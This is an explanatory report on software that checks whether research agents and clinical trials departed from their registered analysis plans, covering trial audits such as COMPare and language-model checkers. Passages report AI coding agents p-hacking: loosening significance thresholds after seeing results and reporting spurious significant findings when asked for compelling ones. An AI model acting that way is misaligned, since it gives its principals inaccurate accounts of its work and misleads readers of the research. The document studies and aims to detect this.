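# Automated detection of outcome switching and analysis-plan deviations by research agents

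## What does it mean for a research agent to depart from its analysis plan?

Automated checking of analysis plans uses software to compare the analysis a researcher planned with the one they ran or reported. Its best-known target is outcome switching, which means reporting a different outcome from the planned one, or changing its rank, definition or time point, without saying so. Medical researchers have long looked for this by hand in clinical trials. The same worry now applies to research agents, which are AI systems that plan a study, run the analysis code and write up the result with little human help.

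Such agents are already in use. Anthropic's model Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), under a human author's direction. More often, a researcher hands over only the data analysis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents (programs that read files, write code and run it).

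An agent that can try many analyses can report whichever one gives the wanted result, and the report may look normal. The traditional safeguard is to write down the planned analysis before seeing the results and compare it with the reported analysis afterwards. A checker is software that makes this comparison and flags the differences.

### What a plan and a registration contain

An analysis plan fixes the question, outcomes, data, exclusions, statistical test and decision rule before anyone sees the results. AsPredicted, a website where researchers file such plans, uses a form with eight fields: whether the data exist yet, the hypothesis, the dependent variable, the conditions, the analyses, the exclusions, the sample size, and anything else. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adapts this form to experiments that use language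 models. Entries must be exact. The dependent variable must be a formula, and the exclusions field must define both an unusable output and what happens to it, for instance one rerun and then removal.

The primary outcome is the one measurement on which a study's main conclusion rests. A study may measure a dozen things, and the results will not all support the same conclusion, so the plan names the primary outcome in advance. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to name it for every confirmatory analysis (one that tests a hypothesis set in advance), along with the test and the threshold for interpreting the test's result.

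A registration is a dated public or tamper-evident record of the plan. Economists use the term "pre-analysis plan" and psychologists use "preregistration"; Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, use "registration" for all of these. APA's *Preregistration*, guidance for authors in psychology, asks for a time-stamped, read-only record and advises against documents that authors host themselves. A file on the analyst's own machine is still a plan, but its date is harder to prove. *Scientific Agents* (2026) used a local file whose timestamp precedes the first main run by about 35 minutes, and it declines to call that file an external registration.

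### Why an unplanned choice of outcome misleads

In a hypothetical study, an employer randomly assigns 300 office workers to a lunchtime walking programme or no programme, then gives the records to a research agent. The plan's primary outcome is hours of sleep per night in week 8, measured by a wristband. The records also include five other outcomes for that week: time taken to fall asleep, night wakings, self-rated sleep quality, daytime tiredness and mood. In this example, the programme has no effect on any of the six outcomes.

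With the usual 5% threshold, each test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the outcomes are independent of one another, the chance that all *k* tests find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so

chance of at least one positive result = 1 − 0.95^*k*

The chance of at least one false positive is 5% with one outcome, about 10% with two, 26% with six and 40% with ten, if the outcomes are independent. Statisticians call this rise multiplicity. The American drug regulator, the FDA, compares it to the weather, where a 10% chance of rain today and a 10% chance tomorrow make nearly a 20% chance of rain on at least one of the two days. Sleep measurements from the same people tend to move together, so the true figure for the walking study would be somewhat below 26%, but still above the 5% that a reader assumes.

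The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so readers can apply it only if they know that number. The textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* discusses a notorious case, Daryl Bem's 2011 experiment on whether people can foresee the future. Bem tested five categories of picture against guessing, and one of them, erotic pictures, gave a p-value of 0.013. (A p-value is the chance of data at least this extreme if there is no effect.) That result is significant at the 0.05 threshold but not at the corrected threshold of 0.01. Readers could work this out because the paper reported all five tests. If it had reported only the test of erotic pictures, they would have had no reason to object.

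None of this requires bad intent, or even many tests. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a minimum-wage rise that looks at the data, sees a larger response among teenagers than among adults, and then tests the effect on teenagers. The agent may run a single test correctly, but the 5% guarantee applies only to an analysis fixed beforehand. The probability of a low p-value *given that the data led the agent to this analysis* can be much higher.

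### Sorting deviations

Willroth and Atherton (2024) define a deviation as any discrepancy between what the authors said in the registration they would do and what they did in the final article. For an agent, the definition should be slightly broader and cover any difference between the planned analysis and the one it ran or reported, since an agent may report a different analysis from the one it ran. Willroth and Atherton list ten types of deviation, but six classes are enough for checking an agent's work, and the walking study can illustrate each.

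| What changed | Under the plan | What the agent ran or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Hours of sleep in week 8 | Self-rated sleep quality in week 8 |
| Participants or data | All 300 workers | The 180 workers at head office |
| Exclusions | Workers with fewer than four recorded nights | Workers with fewer than six recorded nights |
| Statistical model | Adjusts for sleep before the programme | Adjusts for age and job grade instead |
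| Stopping rule | One analysis, after all 300 finish | Analysis after 200, when p first fell below 0.05 |
| Decision rule | Two-sided test, p below 0.05 | One-sided test, after a two-sided p of 0.08 |

Some outcome switches are less obvious. The agent could keep hours of sleep as the outcome but report it at week 4 instead of the planned week, or replace the average with the share of workers who sleep at least seven hours. Cummins and colleagues describe a hypothetical example of the second kind, a diabetes trial whose registered outcome was the change in a blood-sugar measure but whose paper reported the proportion of patients below a cut-off. The switch is easy to overlook because both outcomes come from the same blood test.

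Changing the decision rule looks like the smallest change in the table, but it can double the false-positive rate. A one-sided test counts only effects in one direction, so it can turn a p-value of 0.08 into 0.04. As *Preregistration and Transparency* explains, an analyst who switches to it only when the two-sided test narrowly fails has a false-positive rate of 10%, not 5%. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that agents also change the decision rule. In its experiment, two agents were told to look for defensible results that fitted a hypothesis. One agent's estimates barely changed but its verdicts flipped, and in one run it loosened its significance threshold to include a p-value of 0.10.

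The same change to an analysis plan can be harmless or damaging depending on when it was made. Suppose the agent raises the exclusion limit from four nights to six because the wristband's manual calls shorter records unreliable. If it does so before comparing the two groups, it cannot have chosen the limit for its effect on the answer. If it has already seen p = 0.12 with four nights and p = 0.04 with six, citing the manual does little to show that the result didn't influence the choice. Willroth and Atherton distinguish five moments when a change can occur, from before data collection to after the results of the planned analysis are known. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software packages that language models invent, records 20 changes to its plan: 13 before its first live check of the package registries, six after that check but before anyone saw a result for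 any group, and one after the analysis.

Finally, a deviation can be disclosed, meaning that the report states it openly, or undisclosed. Human researchers often don't disclose their deviations. Willroth and Atherton cite an examination of 27 preregistered psychology studies, which found that 93% deviated from their plans in some way and that 36% of the deviating studies disclosed none of their deviations. They also asked 34 journal editors how a deviation would affect their view of a manuscript, from 1 (significantly worse) to 5 (significantly better). Deviations that the authors explained scored 3.3 on average, while those that came to light only in peer review scored 1.3.

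Disclosure and timing are separate matters, though. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) discloses that some arms of the experiment had fewer runs than registered, and that one hypothesis rests on a statistic the researchers chose after seeing the result reverse. Both deviations are reported honestly, but the choice of statistic is much more worrying.

### Errors, exploration and good deviations

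An error is a mistake in the work, and it can occur even when the agent follows the plan exactly. If the wristband file stores minutes and the agent's code reads them as hours, the agent can complete every planned step and still get a meaningless answer. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that its code used the wrong data field, so one of its studies audited the wrong program for 384 readings. Every automated gate passed because each tested only whether the code was identical across conditions, and the same wrong program appeared in all of them. This could also be called a deviation if the plan named the right program, but nobody chose the wrong program for its result, and there was no change for a checker to detect.

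Exploratory analysis looks for hypotheses instead of testing one. The agent in the walking study may examine all six outcomes, find that self-rated sleep quality improved, and report under a separate heading that this result was unplanned and should be tested on new data. That is useful, and it is not outcome switching. The Center for Open Science, which runs a large registry, holds that planned tests and chance discoveries are both vital to science and that the harm comes from conflating them. A checker that flags every unplanned analysis, even those labelled as unplanned, would penalise agents for honest reporting.

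A plan can also leave a choice open. If it reads "adjust for earlier sleep" but doesn't give the number of nights, any number the agent chooses is compatible with it. Willroth and Atherton call this an unregistered step and want it reported separately from deviations.

Some deviations make a study better. Suppose a faulty batch of wristbands recorded 24 hours of sleep a night for eleven workers. The plan excludes people only for missing nights, so following it would keep these workers' plainly false data. *Preregistration and Transparency* gives the example of participants too drunk to respond meaningfully, and argues that removing them makes the test more severe, meaning more likely to expose a false prediction. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) names five occasions for departing from a plan: unforeseen events, errors in the registration, missing information, violated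 assumptions, and the failure of a background hypothesis the test relied on. Sometimes the analyst has no choice but to deviate. The registered model for one hypothesis in *Frontier Lag* (2026) required the authors' type of institution and the type of publication venue, but the data had neither field. A flag from a checker is therefore a reason to examine the deviation and should not be read as a finding of misconduct.

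### What differs when an agent is the analyst

Cost used to limit this kind of searching. Vaccaro makes this point about experiments in which AI agents are the subjects. Research on people also leaves many choices open, but recruiting and paying participants is slow and expensive, whereas another run with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies. The same point applies when agents are the analysts. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset and reported one. An analysis took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. If there were no real effects, 100 independent tests would yield at least one positive result more than 99% of the time. Models fitted to the same data are far from independent, so that figure is an upper bound, but the agents clearly had many results to choose from. When Gunsilius and colleagues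 asked four agents for a compelling finding on simulated data with no effects, the agents reported a significant one 54% to 98% of the time.

Reading the reports more carefully does not solve the problem. Miao and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a summary of each reported analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and the reviewer judged 86% of them free of major methodological error. Most of the analyses were individually sound, but a reader could not see the other 99 analyses.

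An agent's trajectory (the complete log of its run, with messages, code, tool calls and outputs) can preserve every analysis it tries, in order, whereas a human analyst's abandoned attempts usually vanish, sometimes even from the analyst's memory. The log can therefore help show when a plan changed, which is where human disclosure is weakest. The Meta-Research Center's *Multi-Stage Registration* points out that readers of an ordinary preregistered study can only take the researcher's word for when and why a change happened. Researchers can also reset an agent and run it again on altered data, as Gunsilius and colleagues do, to see whether its choice of analysis depends on the result.

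### What a checker compares, and how to score it

A checker may have the plan, the code, the log and the report to work with, and what it can find depends on which of them it compares. RegCheck, built by Cummins and colleagues, compares the registration with the paper. It retrieves the relevant passages from each and asks a language model to choose between deviation, no deviation and insufficient evidence. In the walking study, this would probably expose the swap from hours of sleep to sleep quality. It would miss an agent that excluded everyone with fewer than six nights but wrote "fewer than four" in the report, because the report matches the plan and only the code differs. And if the final script contains only a test of sleep quality, the checker needs the log to find out that the agent tried all six outcomes first.

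Either a deterministic check or a model judge can make the comparison. A deterministic check is fixed code that gives the same verdict every time, and a model judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a deviation or fault is present. Fixed code can check whether a limit is four or six, but a judge is needed to decide whether "restful nights" means the registered outcome.

We can measure a checker's performance with three numbers. Suppose it examines ten items in the walking study, and an expert has established that four deviate from the plan and six do not. The checker flags five items, three of which really deviate.

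- Recall is the share of real faults that it flagged: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flagged: 2 of 6, or 33%.

None of these measures is much use alone. For example, a checker that flags everything has perfect recall. Precision also depends heavily on how common deviations are. If the same checker reviewed 100 items with only four deviations, at the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag three real deviations and 32 sound items, and its precision would fall to about 9%. A checker that performs well on test cases with many planted faults may therefore produce mostly false alarms on a study that largely follows its plan.

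The scores also depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a deviation, and Willroth and Atherton found that journal editors disagreed even about that. The scores depend, too, on how the evaluator treats "insufficient evidence" verdicts. If the checker returned that verdict on the one deviation it failed to flag, counting it as a miss gives a recall of 75%, while excluding undecided items gives 100%.

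## What did audits of clinical trials find, and how were they done?

Nearly all the evidence on how often researchers depart from their plans comes from medicine. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviewed 89 articles that compared plans with publications, and all but two dealt with clinical trials or systematic reviews. Trials are easier to audit than most research because many of their plans are public. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and since 2005 a group of leading medical journals has required registration before the first patient enrols. Auditors compared trial plans with publications by hand, the same task an automated checker performs, so their work gives some idea of how common deviations are and where the comparison goes wrong.

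### How COMPare checked 67 trials

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes an unusually detailed audit of all 67 trials published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The team wanted to correct the record as well as measure the problem, so they wrote to the journal about every trial that had misreported its outcomes.

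Their standard was CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials that all five journals were listed as endorsing. Under the 2010 version, then in force, authors were supposed to define their planned primary and secondary outcomes completely, including how and when they measured them, and to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". According to the *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, the clause about changes was added in response to evidence that authors often published unplanned outcomes while ignoring planned ones. Researchers could therefore change an outcome as long as they reported the change in the paper. Under the current version, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, authors should still report important changes made after the trial began, with reasons, explicitly including any unplanned outcomes or analyses.

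For each trial, a coder first decided which document contained the plan. The first choice was a protocol, the full description of a trial's design, dated before the trial began. A later protocol was acceptable if it had a change log from which the coder could work out the original outcomes. If neither was public, the coder used the last archived version of the trial's registry entry dated before the trial began. Coders often had to use the registry because only 29 of the 67 trials (43%) had a public pre-trial protocol.

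The coder then listed every planned outcome on a data sheet, read the paper and its appendices in full, and marked whether each outcome appeared and whether it had kept its rank as primary or secondary. The coder also listed every outcome in the paper that was missing from the plan, unless the authors had identified it as new. The same measurement at two time points counted as two outcomes. An outcome described in different words still counted as reported. A second researcher checked each sheet, and then a senior academic repeated the whole extraction with the team. Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours.

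If a paper declared a change, the coders scored that outcome as correctly reported and did not judge the reason. (A later section asks when a disclosed change can still bias the result.)

### What the coders counted

The 67 trials had planned 97 primary outcomes. The papers reported 74 of them as primary and four at a lower rank, and left out the other 19. They also left out 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes and reported one at the wrong rank. They added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial, and declared only 14% of all the outcomes they added. This makes 756 discrepancies in total. At least one discrepancy called for a letter in 58 trials (87%).

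The results for the *New England Journal of Medicine* depend heavily on which outcomes the auditor counts. Its 22 trials had planned 28 primary outcomes, and the papers reported 27 of them correctly. A checker that looked only at primary outcomes would have given the journal an almost perfect score. But the papers reported only 190 of 404 planned secondary outcomes and added 63 others without disclosing the change, so 20 of the 22 trials needed a letter.

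The only misreported primary outcome was in ASTRAL-1, a trial of the drug combination sofosbuvir–velpatasvir for hepatitis C. One of the trial's two planned primary outcomes was how many patients stopped treatment because of side effects, but the paper reported it as a secondary outcome. Only one of the 624 patients who took the drugs had stopped for that reason, so there was hardly any bad news to hide, but CONSORT still required the authors to declare the change.

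The journal's editors disagreed with COMPare's coding of ASTRAL-1 and sent journalists a list of six supposed errors. One concerned a planned outcome that COMPare had marked as missing, whether the virus was undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The editors pointed to a table with results for week 4, but those results were from the fourth week of the twelve-week treatment. Another planned outcome covered the period up to week 8, while the paper gave results only for weeks 2 and 4. A third was the change in the amount of virus since the start of the trial. The editors argued that readers could infer it from the average starting level and the share of patients with no detectable virus, but calculating the change also requires the average level at follow-up.

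Goldacre and colleagues conclude that the editors were wrong on all six points. They are judging their own work, but anyone with the trial's documents can check the week-4 example. An automated checker could confuse the two outcomes in that example, because they have the same measurement, threshold and week number and differ only in the date from which the weeks are counted.

COMPare published all its coding sheets, so trialists and editors could look for mistakes. The team learned of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies, an error rate of 0.26%. In both cases the coders had marked an outcome as missing when the trialists had reported it in the running text, in very different words. This is good evidence that few of COMPare's flags were false. It is much weaker evidence about recall, because trialists who had good reason to contest a false flag had no reason to point out a deviation that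 the coders had missed.

### What editors and trialists objected to

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters COMPare sent (40%). The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. *Annals* and the *BMJ* accepted theirs as online comments, and *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* issued the only formal correction to a paper's outcomes. In a companion paper on the trialists' replies, Goldacre and colleagues report that 20 research teams responded to the published letters and that eight teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy.

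Some objections misdescribed the method. The editors of *Annals*, for example, wrongly called it a check for exact word matches. Other objections raised real difficulties for automating the comparison.

Several editors objected to COMPare's use of registries. *Annals* described initial registry data as often containing "outdated, vague or erroneous entries", and *JAMA* considered inaccurate entries a matter for registry overseers. COMPare replied that it had used registry entries only when no pre-trial protocol was public, and that trialists in many countries have a legal duty to register their outcomes accurately. An outdated entry can still show what the researchers planned before the trial started, which is what an auditor wants to know. Vagueness is a more serious problem. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015)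 found 18 audits that had counted unclear or undefined primary outcomes in registries, and in the median audit 15% of entries had one. COMPare answered that in such cases the paper should admit that its outcomes were inadequately specified in advance. That would be honest, but a checker still couldn't tell whether the reported outcome was the planned one.

*Annals* also preferred to rely on protocols, which its editors could read during review. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public pre-trial protocol, so readers could not repeat the editors' check. One paper stated that its protocol was available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* later corrected the statement. The *New England Journal* had a better case, because 19 of its 22 trials had public pre-trial protocols. Its editors argued that any interested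 reader could compare these with the papers. Readers could do so in principle, but few will, because checking a single paper can take up to seven hours.

Another objection was that the changes were trivial. The editors of *Annals* reviewed the articles that COMPare had audited and said they found no inconsistency with the protocols that would justify a change in interpretation. COMPare replied that CONSORT makes no exception for changes that leave the main result intact, and that a permissive culture also lets through the changes that matter. Both points seem partly right. COMPare measured compliance with a reporting rule and counted a missing secondary time point the same as a missing primary outcome, so we can't infer from its 756 discrepancies how many of the trials reached a misleading conclusion.

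Papers in *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* included 116 new outcomes without declaring that they were new. This weakens the claim by the journals' editors that they lacked the space to print every planned outcome.

The trialists' best argument was about timing. The PATHWAY-2 team, which tested blood-pressure drugs, replied that it had published a detailed analysis plan before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. COMPare answered that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after the trial *begins*. This is a correct reading of the guideline, though researchers who are still blinded can hardly choose an outcome for its effect on the result. Readers can only take that into account if the paper reports the change and when it happened.

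COMPare also followed the rule that changes to outcomes must be disclosed. Its team added two outcomes at the end of the study, one of them in response to the editors' remarks about protocols, and reported in the paper that neither was in the original plan.

### How common changed outcomes are

COMPare covered trials from six weeks of five prestigious journals, but audits of other trials have also found many changed outcomes. Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 of these audits. In the median audit, 31% of trials had a published primary outcome that differed from the registered one. The share ranged from 0% to 100%, but the audit that found 100% had only one trial to compare.

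*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies change a primary outcome and 50% to 75% change a secondary outcome. These ranges are confidence intervals for the average, and individual audits vary much more. Under the paper's model, a new audit could plausibly find changed primary outcomes in 10% to 68% of its studies.

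Much of this variation may come from differences in the auditors' definitions and in the version of the plan they used. The table below gives several results for primary outcomes, including those from *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* and a German study by Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*.

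| Audit | What the auditors compared with the paper | Trials with a changed primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, 18 audits | Current registry entry | 26% (median) |
| Jones and colleagues, 6 audits | Outcome registered before enrolment | 41% (median) |
| Goldacre and colleagues, 67 trials | Protocol or entry from before the trial | 19% |
| *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, 212 trials | Registry entry | 49% |
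| *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, 54 trials | Original outcome specification | 83% |
| Holst and colleagues, 292 trials | Latest registry entry | 41% |
| Holst and colleagues, 292 trials | Every stage since the trial started | 55% |

The trials in the two audits probably differed less than the gap between 19% and 83% suggests, because the audits counted different things. COMPare's 19% covers only planned primary outcomes that were missing or no longer reported as primary. It leaves out papers that added a new primary outcome, and it treats declared changes as correct. The sleep audit also counted clarifications, such as a more precise definition of the same outcome, and these were the most common type of change it found. When it counted only high-impact changes to primary outcomes, its figure fell from 83% to 48%.

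Some researchers probably do change outcomes to get a better result, but a change alone doesn't prove this, and these audits don't show how often it happens. Jones and colleagues found eight audits that had looked at the effect of changes on statistical significance. In the median audit, half of the changes favoured a significant result. Often the auditors could not tell, because the paper didn't report the abandoned outcome. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* gives a similar range, 49% to 66%. But in the seven articles that allowed the comparison, studies with a discrepancy were no more likely than others to contain a significant result.

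Authors rarely mention the changes. In the pooled estimate, between 4% and 19% of studies with a changed outcome disclosed a change. Of the 104 COVID-19 trials that switched a primary outcome, 16 gave a justification.

### Changes that the latest registry entry hides

Researchers can edit a registry entry at any time. This is reasonable because plans change and the public should have current information, but edits can also hide a switched outcome. Suppose the employer in the walking study registers hours of sleep as the primary outcome, sees no effect, changes the entry to self-rated sleep quality, and publishes a paper on sleep quality. The paper now matches the current entry, and only the entry's history shows that the outcome changed.

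Jones and colleagues suspected that researchers often edit registry entries to fit the paper, because audits that used outcomes registered before enrolment found more discrepancies than audits that used the current entry. The comparison is indirect, because the two groups of audits looked at different trials. The larger 2023 analysis tested the same idea and found at most weak support for it.

Holst and colleagues examined changes to primary outcomes in the registry entries of all 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres had completed between 2009 and 2017, with published results and an entry in one of two registries. Software downloaded every historical version of each entry. Two reviewers then compared the primary outcomes listed when the trial started, when it was completed, when its results were published, and in the latest version. They called a change major if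 it added or removed a primary outcome or swapped one with a secondary outcome, and minor if it altered the measurement, timing or level of detail.

In 393 of the trials (23%), the registered primary outcome changed after the trial had started, and in 142 (8%) the change was major. In 131 trials, the registered primary outcome changed after the results had been published.

The reviewers also read the papers for a random sample of 292 trials. In 120 of these, the paper differed from the latest registry entry. In another 41, the paper matched the latest entry, but the outcome had changed earlier in the entry's history. In total, 161 trials (55%) had some change. A checker that compared the paper only with the latest entry would have missed 41 of them, so its recall could not have exceeded 75%. Most of the changes it would have missed were minor, but 13 trials had a major one.

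Of the 161 papers, only two mentioned a change. One said that some primary outcomes would appear in a separate article, and the other called its new outcome a "more sensitive and direct measurement". Holst and colleagues stress that many of the undisclosed changes may have had plausible reasons too. They didn't have the data to estimate how many were selective reporting.

### Changes to the statistical analysis

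Most audits check only outcomes, although the same outcome can give different results under different statistical models. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* found only 12 articles, covering 404 studies, with data on changes to the analysis. Its pooled estimate was that between 19% and 52% of studies had such a change.

In *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, Cro, Forbes and colleagues (2020) examined 101 trials published in six general medical journals in early 2018, of which 89 had a public analysis plan. In 54 of the 89 (61%), the published analysis had at least one unexplained difference from the plan. For another 13 trials, the papers described their methods too incompletely for the reviewers to tell. The most common differences were in the statistical model and in which participants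 the analysis included. Many of the plans were dated after the trial had begun, so the review could have missed earlier changes.

Research agents often receive a dataset in which someone else has already chosen and measured the outcomes. The choices left to the agent are then mostly about the statistical model, the exclusions and the treatment of missing data, which the trial audits covered least.

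### Did registration change the results?

If researchers used to pick favourable outcomes, requiring them to name the primary outcome in advance should produce fewer positive trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found such a fall in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, which compared 55 large trials of cardiovascular treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, after ClinicalTrials.gov opened, only two (8%) did.

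The drop is striking, but registration may not have caused all of it. The comparison covers a small group of trials before and after registration, and other things changed over the same decades. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, for example, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The older trials also have no registry entries, so nobody can check how many of them switched outcomes. The audits above show that registration alone doesn't stop researchers from changing outcomes. If registration did reduce the number of positive results, it may have done so because researchers expected someone to check their work.

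### What an automated checker would need

COMPare's team had planned to keep monitoring the journals, but gave up because of the workload and because the journals rejected so many of its letters. Software could remove most of the workload, but a fast checker is of little use if it compares the wrong documents or counts the wrong things. The next section looks at how well language models do the reading.

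A checker needs a rule for which document governs. For PATHWAY-2, COMPare found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A researcher could have published almost any of those outcomes and cited a document to support the choice. COMPare's order of preference settles most cases. It uses a protocol from before the trial started or, if there is none, a registry entry from before the start. But when two documents of the same date disagree, a checker should report that there was no single plan rather than silently choose one. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* proposes the simpler solution of naming one public document as the version of record and having all the others refer to it. An agent's operator can easily arrange this by requiring a single plan file before the run begins.

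The checker also needs every dated version of that file and a definition of "the start". A trial starts when the first patient enrols. An agent usually works with existing data, so the equivalent moment is when it first gains access to the outcomes. In the walking study, an edit made before the agent opens the sleep records is a revision of the plan, but the same edit made afterwards is a deviation, even if the final plan and the report agree.

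Finally, it has to count item by item, because a single verdict on whether a report "follows the plan" would have hidden the contrast between primary and secondary outcomes in the *New England Journal*. A better format would follow COMPare's sheets, with one row for each planned or unplanned outcome and entries for its rank, whether the report includes it and whether the report declares any change. Time points need their own rows, as the week-4 dispute shows. Marking severity separately, as the German study did by dividing changes into major and minor, would keep a swapped primary outcome from getting lost in a long list of clarifications.

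People will disagree about some rows even when the categories are clear. Holst and colleagues measured agreement between their reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 when the reviewers compared two versions of a registry entry, but 0.46 when they compared an entry with a paper, partly because 48 of the 292 papers never explicitly named their primary outcome. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion, but a checker scored against either reviewer alone would have been marked wrong on some rows where it was not clearly mistaken.

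## How well can a language model compare a registration with a paper?

COMPare's coders spent hours on each trial, and language models could cut that to minutes. So far, researchers have mostly tested the models on an easier task, comparing two versions of the same registry entry. Both versions have the same fields in the same order, whereas a paper may define an outcome partly in the methods, partly in a table and partly in a supplement. Accuracy on the easier task is high, with some caveats, but there are far fewer accuracy figures for comparing a registration with a paper.

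### Changes between registry versions

Two teams presented studies of this kind at the 2025 Peer Review Congress. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to compare the primary outcomes in a trial's registry entry at the start of the study with those in the entry's final version. The model looked for outcomes that the trial's researchers had added, removed or substantially modified, for instance by changing the method or timing of measurement.

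The team applied the model to 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs, all started between 2008 and 2022. It flagged a change in 11,078 (40.7%). The team checked the model's answers against 100 hand-labelled records. Some trials appear in more than one row of the table.

| Type of change to a primary outcome | Share of trials flagged | F1 score on the labelled records |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome added | 14.1% | 0.88 |
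| Outcome removed | 11.5% | 0.81 |
| Outcome substantially modified | 33.4% | 0.67 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect. An F1 of 0.67 means that for every real change the model found, it made about one error, either a missed change or a false flag. This is a weak score for modified outcomes, which matter most to the total because 9,105 of the 11,078 flagged trials had one. F1 also treats misses and false flags alike, so it can't show whether the 40.7% rate is too high or too low. Holst and colleagues checked German trials by hand and found that 23% had changed a registered primary outcome after the trial started. The gap between the two rates may come from differences in the trials or definitions, or from the model's mistakes.

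Comparisons between groups of trials are probably more reliable, as long as the model makes mistakes about equally often in each group. Industry-funded trials changed their primary outcomes more often than other trials (47.7% vs. 32.9%). The difference also appears among added and removed outcomes, where the model was more accurate. Changes became less common over the years.

### Splitting an outcome into elements

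Modifications are hard to detect because the checker has to decide whether new wording describes a new outcome. Ying, Vorland and colleagues broke this decision into smaller ones in *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, presented at the same congress. They started from a standard five-element definition of an outcome, which the table applies to the walking study.

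| Element | What it specifies | Planned outcome | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The aspect of health or behaviour | Sleep | Mood |
| Measurement | The instrument or observation | Hours recorded by a wristband | A sleep questionnaire |
| Metric | The value for each person | Hours per night in week 8 | Change since before the programme |
| Aggregation method | How the analysis combines people's values | Average | Share who sleep at least seven hours |
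| Time point | When the measurement takes place | Week 8 | Week 4 |

*An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper that followed in July 2026, drops the domain because researchers aren't asked to enter one on ClinicalTrials.gov and the team could not infer it reliably. The omission probably matters little, since a switch from sleep to mood would still show up as a different measurement. The paper also replaces the aggregation method with the variable type (continuous or categorical) and any cut-off that defines a category, such as seven hours.

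The team developed its prompts on 225 trials, correcting errors batch by batch until further changes stopped helping, then tested them on 150 others. All were completed randomised trials whose researchers had registered outcomes before the trial started and later posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The software compared the last version of each trial's registry entry from before it started with the latest version, which included information from the posted results.

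Language models first define most of the elements for every outcome in both versions, following instructions and worked examples that run to thousands of words. GPT-4o then pairs each planned outcome with its closest counterpart in the later version. Planned outcomes without a counterpart count as missing, and later outcomes without one count as added. The software then compares each pair element by element, using ordinary code for elements with fixed categories, such as continuous or categorical, and language models for free text. For every model task except the pairing, three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini) answer each question, and the software takes the answer that at least two of them give.

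The software then gives each element one of four labels: no change, change in definition, more complete or less complete. One trial of treatments for a form of spinal arthritis shows why the last two are useful. It registered the share of patients with "no radiographic progression" on a scoring scale for X-rays, but did not specify how large a rise in the score would count as progression, so the model o1 recorded the cut-off as "Not reported". If a later version had supplied a number, the software would have labelled the entry more complete, because there was no earlier number to contradict.

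### What the accuracy figures mean

According to the human raters, 203 of the 1,032 planned outcomes were missing from the latest versions, and 431 of the 1,260 outcomes in those versions were new. The software identified 195 of the missing outcomes (96%) and 422 of the new ones (98%). It also detected every change of rank, such as from primary to secondary outcome. Among the outcomes it paired correctly, it detected changes with a recall of 97% and a precision of 95%.

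The precision is less impressive than it sounds because 689 of the 821 pairs had changed in some way. A checker that flagged every pair would have had a precision of 84%. The rounded figures imply that the software flagged about 35 of the 132 unchanged pairs, a false-alarm rate of roughly 27%. If only one outcome in ten had changed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision below one third.

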